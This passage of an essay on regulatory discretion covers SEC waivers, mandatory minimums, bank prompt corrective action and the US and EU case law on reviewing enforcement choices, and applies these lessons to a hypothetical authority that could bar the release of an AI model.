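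Velikonja (2019) told a House committee about her database of SEC enforcement actions since fiscal year 2007, which covers more than 15,000 defendants. Supporters of a bill to restrict waivers cited her 2015 study, *Waiving Disqualification*. Knight replied in *American Banker* that there was no evidence the bill would help anyone except the lawyers and compliance staff who would do the extra paperwork.

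The commissioners disagreed about waivers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Commissioner Gallagher Discusses the SEC's "Wavering on Waivers"* quotes Daniel Gallagher as saying that for many disqualifications "the legislative and regulatory history is silent". If nobody recorded what a disqualification was meant to prevent, it is hard to say when waiving it is safe. Kara Stein disliked being able only to grant or refuse a waiver, and welcomed one that the SEC gave a bank on conditions. According to Carlton Fields' *SEC Waivers With Strings Attached*, a consultant had to report every year for five years, the bank had to submit the reports for publication, and the SEC could revoke the waiver or add conditions during that time. Like an integrity agreement, the conditional waiver used the penalty to obtain better compliance, but the public could read the reports.

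Whether a regulator can use waivers as leverage in settlement talks depends partly on which staff handle them. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2019), enforcement staff for years negotiated settlements while other divisions reviewed waiver requests, although they tried to coordinate the timing. This separation made it harder for an enforcement lawyer to promise a waiver or threaten to withhold one, but it also meant that a firm could settle without knowing whether it would be disqualified.

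In 2019 Chairman Jay Clayton allowed commissioners to consider a settlement offer and a waiver request at the same time. Acting chair Allison Herren Lee ended that practice in 2021, and Chairman Paul Atkins restored it in 2025. A 2019 bill from Representative Maxine Waters would instead have added many hurdles to the waiver process, including a round of public comment, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Chairman Announces Significant Changes to Commission Procedures* (2019). The bill would have "radically reshape[d]" the process, according to Simpson Thacher's *Regulatory and Enforcement Alert* (2019).

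Lawyers at the same law firm, in a version published by JD Supra, warned that firms unsure of getting a waiver would fight cases in court instead of settling. The lawyers were defending their clients' interests, but if they were right, waivers help the SEC obtain settlements. The leniency that Winters criticises would then be part of what the SEC offers in exchange for a quick result.

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, has proposed limiting the SEC's discretion in the industry's favour. In routine cases, a waiver would take effect unless the SEC objected within ten business days. According to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Reform Waiver Process for Disqualifications*, cases of deliberate fraud, felony convictions and certain industry bars would still get a full review. In all other cases, the automatic penalty would be waived by default, so an understaffed SEC would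 grant exemptions without having decided to.

### Mandatory minimum sentences

A mandatory minimum sentence is the shortest prison term a judge may impose for a particular crime. According to Deseret News' *Debate over mandatory minimums rages* (2026), such sentences spread in the United States in the 1980s, along with the war on drugs and concern that judges were sentencing inconsistently. One objection, raised in testimony at a hearing of the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2010), is that they make irrelevant any facts about the crime and the offender that might justify a shorter term.

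Mandatory minimum sentences do not bind the prosecutor, who can usually choose a charge that carries no minimum. A 1997 RAND study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Prosecutorial Discretion, Sentencing Guidelines, and Mandatory Minimum Sentences* concluded that the law had largely transferred judges' authority to prosecutors, who could use it as a "bargaining chip" to obtain cooperation or a guilty plea. The Heritage Foundation's *Reconsidering Mandatory Minimum Sentences* sets out critics' argument that disparities between sentences persist because the discretion that produces them has only moved to prosecutors.

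The best evidence of leniency comes from *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty* (Bjerk, 2005), which studies the "three strikes" laws that many states adopted in the 1990s to impose long sentences on repeat offenders. Prosecutors became significantly more likely to reduce a felony to a misdemeanour when a conviction on the original arrest charge would probably have brought a three-strikes sentence. The laws still lengthened sentences, but by less than their wording implied. The working paper version estimates that ignoring these reductions could overstate the laws' effect on average sentences by almost 30 per cent.

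A prosecutor may reduce a charge out of mercy or in exchange for a guilty plea. In a hypothetical case, a defendant has a 40 per cent chance of conviction at trial, and the prosecutor offers a plea to a lesser crime with a two-year sentence. If the judge would impose three years after a conviction, the expected sentence from going to trial is 1.2 years and the defendant refuses the plea. If the law requires ten years, the expected sentence rises to four years and the defendant accepts. An innocent defendant with a 25 per cent chance of conviction would also accept, because the expected sentence would be 2.5 years. Both pleas would look like mercy in a count of charge reductions.

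This reasoning makes it plausible that minimums induce guilty pleas, but most of the evidence is testimony from people who work with the system. *From The Practitioner's Perch* (2011) describes another source of pressure, the prosecution's control over sentence reductions for defendants who cooperate. A witness told Canadian legislators (openparliament.ca) that minimums "coerce plea deals in some cases". But the witness also said that police sometimes do not make an arrest if they think the penalty is unjust, and that more cases end in dismissal or a plea to another offence. People who are still convicted tend to get longer sentences.

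Minimums could also lead to fewer pleas, because they remove the discount that a judge could otherwise give for pleading guilty to the original charge. A defendant whose prosecutor will not reduce the charge may as well go to trial. Roush made much the same prediction about drug companies and felony pleas. Minimums should therefore produce more pleas only where prosecutors are willing to use a lesser charge. A fair test would have to follow cases from arrest, as Bjerk did, because a study of convictions misses everyone whose charge changed before conviction.

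Courts impose mandatory minimum sentences on many people, whereas prosecutors arranged the Pfizer case so that exclusion would hurt nobody. Whom else the penalty hurts explains this difference better than its severity does, since ten years in prison is ruinous for the person who serves it. Imprisoning one defendant harms a family, but it does not cut off a medicine that millions of patients use. A prosecutor therefore loses little by carrying out the threat of a minimum sentence, which makes the threat credible.

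### A ban on releasing an AI model

Even if a legislature forbade the hypothetical evaluation authority to waive the bar, the authority's officials would still decide whether to record the finding that triggers it. They could test an older version, much as Warner-Lambert's plea covered conduct only up to an earlier date, or let the developer take the finding on a version it never meant to sell, as Pfizer did with a subsidiary. To prevent the second tactic, the statute would have to apply the bar to the model and close copies of it, whoever owns them. If hospitals and government departments depended on the developer, officials would have the same reason to avoid triggering the bar that prosecutors had when patients depended on Pfizer.

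Because there are only a few developers to regulate, the terms of the first settlement could quickly become the standard for all of them, as Turk found in finance. That would be useful if the safeguards were good. But the other developers and outside experts would have had no say in them, and no court would have tested the authority's reading of "adequate".

A release ban covers less than exclusion. Exclusion applies to everything a company sells, including products unconnected with the fraud, while the ban would keep one model off the market and leave the developer its older ones. A developer with other income could afford to refuse a demand, and customers could keep using the models they already had, so the authority could impose the ban with less damage. A start-up with a single model would be closer to TAP's position.

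The official who triggers the ban also faces a weaker check. A prosecutor has to persuade a jury before exclusion or a minimum sentence follows, and in the Stryker case having to do so exposed a poor investigation. The hypothetical authority makes its own finding, and the ban begins at once. It can therefore make its threat more easily than a prosecutor can, even though the penalty is milder.

Some substitutes for exclusion would not work for frontier AI. Punishing executives may deter fraud, but it does not make a dangerous model safe to release. A waiver that the SEC can revoke for five years protects the public only if revoking it stops the activity it allowed. Revocation could stop a developer from running a model on its own computers, but it could not recall the copies once the developer had published the model for anyone to download.

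## Removing discretion: the record of bank capital rules

A prosecutor can avoid an automatic penalty by choosing a lesser charge. Congress tried to limit similar discretion among bank supervisors in 1991, because regulators had let hundreds of failing institutions stay open in the 1980s. It tied restrictions, up to closure, to a bank's capital, which is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose anything, and banks already reported it every quarter.

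### Insolvent thrifts in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many became insolvent, owing more than they owned. A federal fund insured the deposits, so customers had little reason to withdraw them. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) found that 445 thrifts with capital below the 3 per cent minimum received forbearance from their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, between December 1982 and September 1986.

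Waiting was dangerous because the owners of an insolvent thrift can profit from gambling. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets of $95 million, so closing it now would cost the insurance fund $5 million. If it stays open, it can make a risky loan that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $20 million. The owners end up with either $5 million or nothing, so they favour the loan. The fund pays nothing if the loan succeeds and $25 million if it fails, so its expected cost rises to $12.5 million.

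The Congressional Budget Office estimated that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent cost $66 billion, more than half of the $127 billion bill for 1,130 thrifts, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. A critic, Brian Olasov, called the research fundamentally flawed, and a letter in American Banker, *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, replied that he had misrepresented it. The estimate depends on what the thrifts would have fetched if regulators had sold them earlier, which nobody can observe. Regulators hoped the thrifts would recover with time, but according to Woodward (1993), an economist on the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, most troubled thrifts never did, and regulators had closed them by the end of 1992 or were about to.

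Forbearance may have helped local economies for a while. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states with more and less forbearance, using the spread of a type of bank charter in the 1800s to separate its effect from other differences between states. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, then larger falls in both after the policy ended in 1989. The paper estimates that stricter regulation could have avoided the recession of 1990 and 1991, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from differences between states.

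Officials also had reasons of their own to wait. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess?* argues that lenient accounting measures let the insurance fund avoid recognising losses it would have to pay, which protected senior officials' reputations and careers. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list other motives researchers have proposed for supervisors' delays, including fear of starting a panic and elected officials' fear of losing office.

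Supervisors of ordinary commercial banks were also reluctant to be harsh. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. In about half, supervisors' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the shortage. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with bankers. GAO thought they should have taken stronger action in 37 cases. It proposed a "tripwire" system that would require forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices. Congress adopted the idea but made capital the main tripwire.

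### Prompt corrective action, step by step

A section of the U.S. Code, *12 USC 1831o*, sets out the system, which is called prompt corrective action. The statute names five categories of bank, and supervisors set most of the capital ratios that define them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the table gives the ratios in its *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), as amended.

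| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
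| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less | | | |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and the common equity in it absorbs losses first. The first three ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total unweighted assets. A bank must meet every minimum to be classed as adequately capitalised.

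Some restrictions then apply automatically. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and get approval before it buys a company, opens a branch or enters a new line of business. It must also submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and any company that controls it must guarantee the plan, up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets. The supervisor judges whether the plan is realistic and may add harsher measures.

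When a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the supervisor must act but largely chooses how. The bank may not pay its senior executives bonuses or raises without approval, and the supervisor "shall" take at least one further measure from a list. By default, the supervisor must make the bank raise capital or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest it pays on deposits. But the supervisor may skip any of these three measures that it determines would not further the law's purpose, which is to resolve troubled banks at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund. The list also includes dismissing directors, selling subsidiaries, and any other action the supervisor thinks would work better.

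When a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, its supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes control of the bank and sells it or winds it up. The supervisor can choose another course if it documents why that would serve the law's purpose better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. The FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) gives the example of a bank whose recapitalisation deal is awaiting regulators' approval. The decision to take another course lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new one.

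A stricter deadline then requires the supervisor to appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The supervisor can avoid this only if it finds, and the FDIC agrees, that the bank has positive net worth, is keeping to its plan, is profitable or has sustainably rising earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

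A supervisor can therefore still forbear, but it needs another agency's agreement and must put its reasons in writing and decide again every three months. The NRC did none of these things when it dropped the Davis-Besse order. The law also gives supervisors more discretion to be strict than to be lenient. If a supervisor finds a bank unsafe, it may treat the bank as one category lower, but it may not use this power to put a bank in the critical category.

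### What happened after 2008

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the financial crisis was the system's first real test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period:

- 270 had failed.
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks.
- 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund.
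- 30 were open and in neither kind of trouble.

Another 25 banks failed without ever entering the lowest three categories. All 270 failures among the banks that did enter them cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. The median for the other 25 was 29.1 per cent. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

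That comparison leaves out banks that the law may have saved. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the minimum to avoid triggering the restrictions. The officials also said that the 90-day deadline raised bids for failing banks by giving potential buyers time to examine them, and that the law helped state supervisors close banks despite pressure not to. GAO did not measure these benefits.

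A review by the agencies' inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that supervisors had implemented the law appropriately. It attributed the law's limited effect to its reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

A bank's capital falls only after borrowers have missed payments and the bank has recognised losses on their loans, so it is a late sign of trouble. Bad loans at banks that later failed began to diverge from those at healthy banks in 2006, well before most of the failures. GAO calculated that a one-standard-deviation rise in bad loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. A bank could already be collapsing by the time its capital fell. Of the 270 failed banks, 108 skipped the first of the three categories, and nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for no more than two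 quarters.

Supervisors usually saw signs of trouble well before a bank failed. More than four in five of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list in their last two years, typically starting 631 days before failure. The automatic rule took effect too late, but supervisors were free to act earlier on those warnings and often didn't. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action, apart from prompt corrective action itself, until their last 180 days. That share fell to 22 per cent among later failures.

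GAO recommended that supervisors consider extra triggers, such as loan quality. An earlier trigger catches more failing banks but also restricts more healthy ones, so the right level depends on which mistake does more harm. Supervisors have since raised the Tier 1 minimum for an adequately capitalised bank from 4 to 6 per cent and added a common equity test. The restrictions now start sooner, but they still depend on capital.

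### Valuations and ratings

Capital also depends on the estimated value of a bank's assets. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $45 million of Tier 1 capital has a leverage ratio of 4.5 per cent, so it is adequately capitalised if its other ratios are healthy. If it writes down its loans by $6 million, the ratio falls to about 3.9 per cent and the restrictions begin. If it writes them down by $26 million, its equity falls below 2 per cent of assets and the 90-day period begins. A disagreement over 2.6 per cent of the value of the bank's assets can therefore decide whether it stays open. An examiner who accepts an optimistic valuation has forborne without waiving any restriction, and may not realise it.

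Accounting rules sometimes hide losses. Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Banks may record bonds they intend to hold to maturity at roughly what they paid, so those losses did not reduce its capital. At the end of 2022 the losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its parent company's entire equity of about $16 billion. Yet the parent reported a common equity ratio of about 12 per cent, and the bank's own ratio was higher, at more than twice what a well-capitalised bank needs. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day, although it had never triggered prompt corrective action. Four decades earlier, rising interest rates had made thrifts insolvent in much the same way, by cutting the value of their mortgages.

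Supervisors can look beyond capital by using confidential CAMELS ratings, which also cover the quality of a bank's assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5, and a poor one often leads to enforcement. They also depend on which regulator gives them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares ratings by state and federal examiners, who took turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Because the schedule determined whose turn it was, differences between banks cannot easily explain the gap.

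The study also linked lenient state supervision to higher rates of bank failure. It found no evidence that state examiners were hoping for jobs in the industry, and attributed the gap partly to the weight they gave the local economy and partly to their resources. So two honest officials can apply the same standard to the same bank and reach different results, and when a bank is near a threshold, who examines it may matter as much as the rule.

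The public also doesn't see most of the enforcement that follows a poor rating. *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2017) covers capital-related actions at banks that the FDIC supervised between 1996 and 2014. Informal actions are usually confidential and can't be enforced in court, unlike formal actions such as consent orders, which are public and enforceable. In 2010 the FDIC took 881 informal actions, about a third of which were rating downgrades, and 280 formal ones.

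The paper estimates the capital ratio that each bank would have chosen, then tests whether enforcement changed how fast the bank moved towards it. Before the crisis, banks that wanted to reduce their capital did so more slowly after a downgrade. Studies that count only public actions would therefore tend to credit them with the effects of confidential ones such as downgrades. During the crisis, banks that needed more capital built it up faster if they had poor ratings or had been downgraded. The abstract says that formal actions became much more effective at slowing declines in capital during the crisis, but the detailed results support this only weakly, since no kind of enforcement had a statistically significant effect on banks with capital to spare. The results for the period after 2010 were unclear.

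On this evidence, confidential enforcement probably affects banks. But the public cannot tell whether a supervisor who appears to be forbearing is doing nothing or pressing the bank in private.

### When many banks are weak at once

A supervisor's willingness to close one bank also depends on the health of the others. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, studied bank failures in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. They used a statistical model to estimate a bank's chance of leaving the market in each of several ways. Governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, even after accounting for economic conditions, financial crises and the tendency to spare very large banks.

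Those countries did not have the American rules, so the study does not show that prompt corrective action would bend in the same way, but it suggests when the pressure to bend would be greatest. *Too many to fail: an analysis of time inconsistency in bank closure*, a Bank of England paper, explains why. Healthy banks can buy a single failed rival but cannot afford to buy many, and outsiders, who would run the banks less well, pay less, so rescue becomes the cheaper choice when many banks fail. In the bargaining model's terms, N, the regulator's net gain from imposing the restriction, falls with each additional failure. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, because a bank is safer from closure if the others fail with it.

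Prompt corrective action leaves supervisors some discretion, since they can argue that closing many banks at once would not minimise the deposit insurance fund's long-term losses. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks with too little capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time.

### Why some forbearance may be optimal

Not all economists think supervisors should close every failing bank promptly. *Forbearance and Prompt Corrective Action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2007) models banks that lend against collateral whose value might collapse. In this model, the best policy includes forbearance if a collapse is unlikely enough, and prompt closure if it is likely enough. When collapses are rare, a supervisor that forbears after them can keep worthwhile projects going without having to pay for it often.

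Suppose that closing the insolvent thrift with a $5 million shortfall costs the fund $5 million, while waiting costs nothing if the thrift recovers and $25 million if it does not. Waiting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of recovery is above 80 per cent. Most troubled thrifts did not recover, so the chance was far below that level and a general policy of waiting would have cost the fund more, though waiting might have been right for a few thrifts.

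A supervisor has to be able to identify those few. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* accepts that occasional forbearance can do more good than harm where regulation is sophisticated, because closing weak banks too readily could cause an avoidable collapse. But it argues that supervisors in developing countries should have less freedom to forbear, partly because they have worse information and are more likely to pursue interests other than the public's. Discretion is most valuable when supervisors are well informed and have little to gain for themselves. This is a reason to be cautious about giving a new AI authority much discretion, since its tests are immature and its officials may want things from the developers they test.

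### The OCC's policy of August 2026

American supervisors still have discretion when a bank's capital first weakens, but must act once the shortfall is serious. Under the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters*, revised on August 27, 2026, a bank generally gets a chance to correct a problem before the agency takes action, and examiners should intervene no more than is reasonably necessary. The OCC may set a higher capital requirement for a bank whose leverage ratio is below 8 per cent, twice the level at which it would become undercapitalised. It may issue a binding order, called a prompt corrective action directive, when the bank is undercapitalised, and must issue one when the bank is significantly undercapitalised. The policy does not cover restrictions that apply automatically by law, so examiners cannot use it to soften them.

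The policy also contains a version of the nexus test, under which staff should not impose requirements unrelated to the core purpose of an enforcement action. This should rule out demands for unrelated favours. But banks cannot enforce the policy in court, because it is internal guidance that creates no legal rights. Informal actions are also normally confidential, and banks may reveal them only as OCC rules or other disclosure laws allow, so outsiders can rarely check whether staff have followed the test.

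The OCC aims, where possible, to propose an action within 180 days of starting the examination or other work that revealed the need for one. Many banks in the crisis failed within 180 days of becoming undercapitalised. The OCC can move faster, and can start before capital falls, but only if someone decides the case is urgent.

### From capital ratios to capability tests

A rule is only as automatic as the measurement that triggers it, and the hypothetical evaluation authority would have even more discretion over its measurements than a bank supervisor has. Banks calculate capital under detailed accounting standards, outside auditors check many of their accounts, and a quarterly report can put a bank in a lower category without any finding by an official. The bar on a model requires such a finding, and AI testing has no comparably settled standards.

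A test result can also lag behind the danger, as capital does. If testers do not try hard enough to elicit a dangerous ability, the model passes, and the authority may learn of the ability only after users have found it. The authority's staff may suspect the problem earlier, as bank examiners did, but a rule that depends on the test alone does not require them to act on that suspicion. A rule with several triggers, such as a capability threshold and a report of a serious incident, would miss fewer dangerous models but hold back more safe ones.

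A new test might also find the same weakness in every leading developer's models, because developers use similar methods and often release models within months of one another. Customers of a single barred model would switch to a rival, but if officials barred every leading model, hospitals and government departments would have nothing comparable to use. Officials would then be under the most pressure to find that no model had crossed the threshold.

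## What courts will and will not review

Someone who thinks officials have wrongly spared a firm can ask a court to make the officials apply the law, but American courts usually refuse. A firm that thinks officials have demanded too much has stronger legal rights, but they help only if it can wait for a judgment.

### When courts review a refusal to act

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), Justice Rehnquist, writing for eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices, established a general presumption that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Prisoners awaiting lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had never approved for executions, arguing that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA refused, adding that it could have done so even if it clearly had jurisdiction. All nine justices sided with the agency.

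Rehnquist reasoned that an agency must judge whether it is likely to win a case and whether the money would be better spent on another, and that it knows more about this than a court does. He also noted that an agency that does nothing is not using coercive power over anyone's liberty or property. That is true of the firm it spares, but his argument leaves out the people the restriction protects. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, an appeals court applied *Heckler* to dismiss a challenge to the NRC's refusal to enforce, because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the agency's own regulations gave judges a standard to apply. If people living near Davis-Besse had sued for a shutdown in 2001, a court would probably have dismissed their case for the same reason.

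The presumption does not hold if the statute tells the agency when to enforce. *Heckler* contrasts two uses of "shall". Under a labour law that the Court considered in 1975, the Labor Secretary "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. Courts could review a refusal to sue under that law. The food and drug statute said only that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, which did not oblige any official to pursue them. The hypothetical AI statute is like the second. Its wording, "No developer shall release", restricts developers but does not require the evaluation authority to record a finding.

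Even a duty addressed to the agency may depend on a step that the agency can avoid. By statute, the FDA "shall" withdraw approval of a drug if it finds, after offering a hearing, that the drug is not shown to be safe. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval for some uses of antibiotics in animal feed, but it never held the hearings. An appeals court held in 2014 that the agency was not required to go ahead with them. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on that decision, notes that the Supreme Court has never set out complete rules for reviewing inaction.

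*Heckler* also left open whether courts could review a policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication" of an agency's duties. Justice Brennan added that courts could still review a case where an agency took a bribe not to enforce. He did not discuss cases where an agency spares a firm in return for an unrelated public benefit. Justice Marshall wanted courts to review all refusals to enforce, while deferring to agencies that gave sensible reasons. He hoped the presumption against review would become a "relic", but it is still the law.

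An approval is easier to challenge than a failure to act. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which an official had approved a motorway through a Memphis park under a statute that said he "shall not" do so if there was a feasible alternative. An agency that grants a written waiver therefore takes a legal risk that it could avoid by doing nothing. Outsiders can sometimes force a decision by petitioning for a change to a rule, because courts will review a refusal. The consumer groups' petition to the FDA about Red No. 3 was of this kind.

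### Who may sue

A statute that limits an agency's discretion is of little use in court unless a plaintiff has standing, meaning an injury that a court can recognise and remedy. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told its officers to concentrate on arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent unlawful entrants. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that two statutes said the department "shall" arrest a much wider group. They had evidence that the policy raised their spending on prisons and public services.

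In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held eight to one that the states had no standing. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, accepted that the states' costs were real but held that courts do not traditionally remedy an injury caused by the government's failure to arrest or prosecute someone else. He suggested that the answer might differ if Congress authorised particular victims of weak enforcement to sue, if an agency wholly abandoned its duties, or if a policy also gave people a legal benefit such as a work permit.

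Justice Alito, the only dissenter, asked whether a government that promised to obey 70 per cent of the environmental laws would have "wholly abandoned" them. The majority did not answer. If only total abandonment counts, an agency can protect itself from review by bringing a few token cases.

It is unclear how far the decision extends to the regulation of firms. Kavanaugh confined it to arrests and prosecutions, and Howe (2023), in *Texas and Louisiana lack right to challenge Biden immigration policy, court rules*, stresses that he called it narrow. But Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for a different reason, wrote that the president's constitutional discretion covers the enforcement of all federal laws. If he is right, the majority's reasoning would also apply to an authority that declined to bar an AI model. The Regulatory Review's *Standing and Vacatur in U.S v. Texas* calls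 parts of the justices' analysis puzzling and potentially transformative.

### Suspending a statute

Kavanaugh added that a ruling about who may sue does not decide whether the policy is legal, and that the president has no general power to disregard statutes. The English Parliament rejected a similar power in 1689, when it declared that the Crown could not suspend laws without Parliament's consent. James II, who had recently been overthrown, had suspended laws against Catholics and Protestant dissenters. The American Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and in *Kendall v. United States* (1838) the Supreme Court rejected the idea that this duty lets the president forbid their execution. Alito compared the majority's view of presidential power in *Texas* to the power English kings claimed before 1688.

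The usual reply is that no government can enforce every law against everyone. All five administrations in the 27 years before the *Texas* decision concluded that they lacked the resources to arrest everyone the two statutes covered. If an agency knows of 1,000 violations and can pursue only 100, executing the law faithfully means choosing the 100 well.

This reply justifies setting priorities, but not a promise that nobody will face enforcement. It is also weaker when there are few firms to police, as in frontier AI.

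### Koontz: conditions on permits

The law gives a firm more help when an official asks for something. In 1994 Coy Koontz applied to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida, most of it wetland, and offered to preserve the remaining 11 or so. The local water district told him to either build on only one acre and preserve the rest, or keep his original plan and also pay to improve public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit.

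Earlier cases had held that when the government demands land in return for a building permit, the demand must have an "essential nexus" to the harm the building would do, and a "rough proportionality" to it. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court extended both tests to demands for money and to cases where the owner refuses the demand and is denied the permit. All nine justices agreed that the tests apply when the owner refuses, but four dissented from extending them to money because they feared that courts would end up examining ordinary local fees.

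The two tests resemble the nexus and proportion tests for coercive bargaining, but the legal versions cover much less. They come from the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes, and the Court has developed them in disputes over land. The Court was more lenient towards the government in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned trade secrets that a pesticide maker had to submit to register its products. It held that a company that submits data knowing the conditions has not suffered a taking, provided the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Courts would probably treat an AI developer that had to show its model to an evaluation authority more like Monsanto than like Koontz.

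A developer's position would also depend on whether it had a right to release its model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to state what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A statute letting developers release any model that passed the test would give them a clearer claim than one leaving every release to the authority's judgment.

### Vullo: threats aimed at speech

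In 2018 Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. Lloyd's and two other insurance businesses later settled, each paying a fine of $1.3 million to $7 million and giving up NRA-endorsed insurance programmes.

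In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may criticise a group, but may not coerce others into punishing it for its views. The insurers had sold some unlawful policies, but even if Vullo was entitled to act against those breaches, she could not lawfully offer to ignore them in return for the insurers' help against the NRA.

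The ruling protects firms from being punished for their opinions, not from official pressure in general. According to Allison and colleagues, federal agencies in Operation Choke Point pressed banks from 2011 to drop payday lenders, gun sellers and coin dealers by threatening long examinations and lawsuits. A payday lender that lost its bank account because of its loans could not rely on *Vullo*, because nobody was punishing it for its opinions. An AI developer could rely on it if officials threatened to bar a model because its makers had criticised the government, but probably not if officials made the threat to get a new data centre. The NRA won on the principle but could not recover damages from Vullo. In 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

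### Alrosa: bargains under European law

American courts examine some bargains closely because a bargain can hide coercion. The European Union's highest court has reviewed one kind of bargain less strictly because the firm agreed to it. This kind of bargain arises in competition cases, where the European Commission can either find that a firm broke the law and impose a remedy, or accept commitments the firm offers and make them binding without deciding whether the firm broke the law.

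De Beers, then the world's largest diamond producer, had agreed to buy large quantities of rough diamonds from its main rival, the Russian company Alrosa. The Commission feared that the deal kept Alrosa from competing. The two companies first offered to reduce the sales gradually. After other firms objected, De Beers alone offered to stop buying from Alrosa, and the Commission made that binding in 2006. A lower court annulled the decision as disproportionate.

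In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice reinstated the Commission's decision. A remedy that the Commission imposes must go no further than is needed to end the infringement. When a firm offers commitments instead, the Commission need only check that they address its concerns and that the firm has not offered a less onerous solution that would work as well. It must also consider the interests of third parties. Courts review the Commission's assessment only for manifest error. The Court reasoned that a firm that offers commitments knowingly accepts that they may exceed what the Commission could have imposed.

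That reasoning is sound if the firm could realistically have refused and fought the case, as De Beers probably could. But it does not cover Alrosa, which lost a major customer through a promise it had not made. In *Groupe Canal+ v Commission* (2020), the same court annulled a decision accepting commitments from the film studio Paramount because the decision had disregarded the contractual rights of the French broadcaster Canal+. Both rulings concern competition law, and other European regulators' powers to accept commitments depend on their own statutes.

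### TikTok, 2024–2026

In April 2024 Congress passed a law giving ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns the video app TikTok, 270 days to sell the app's American operations. If it did not sell in time, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or maintain the app (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for 170 million American users. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, evidence of significant progress and binding agreements in place (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack).

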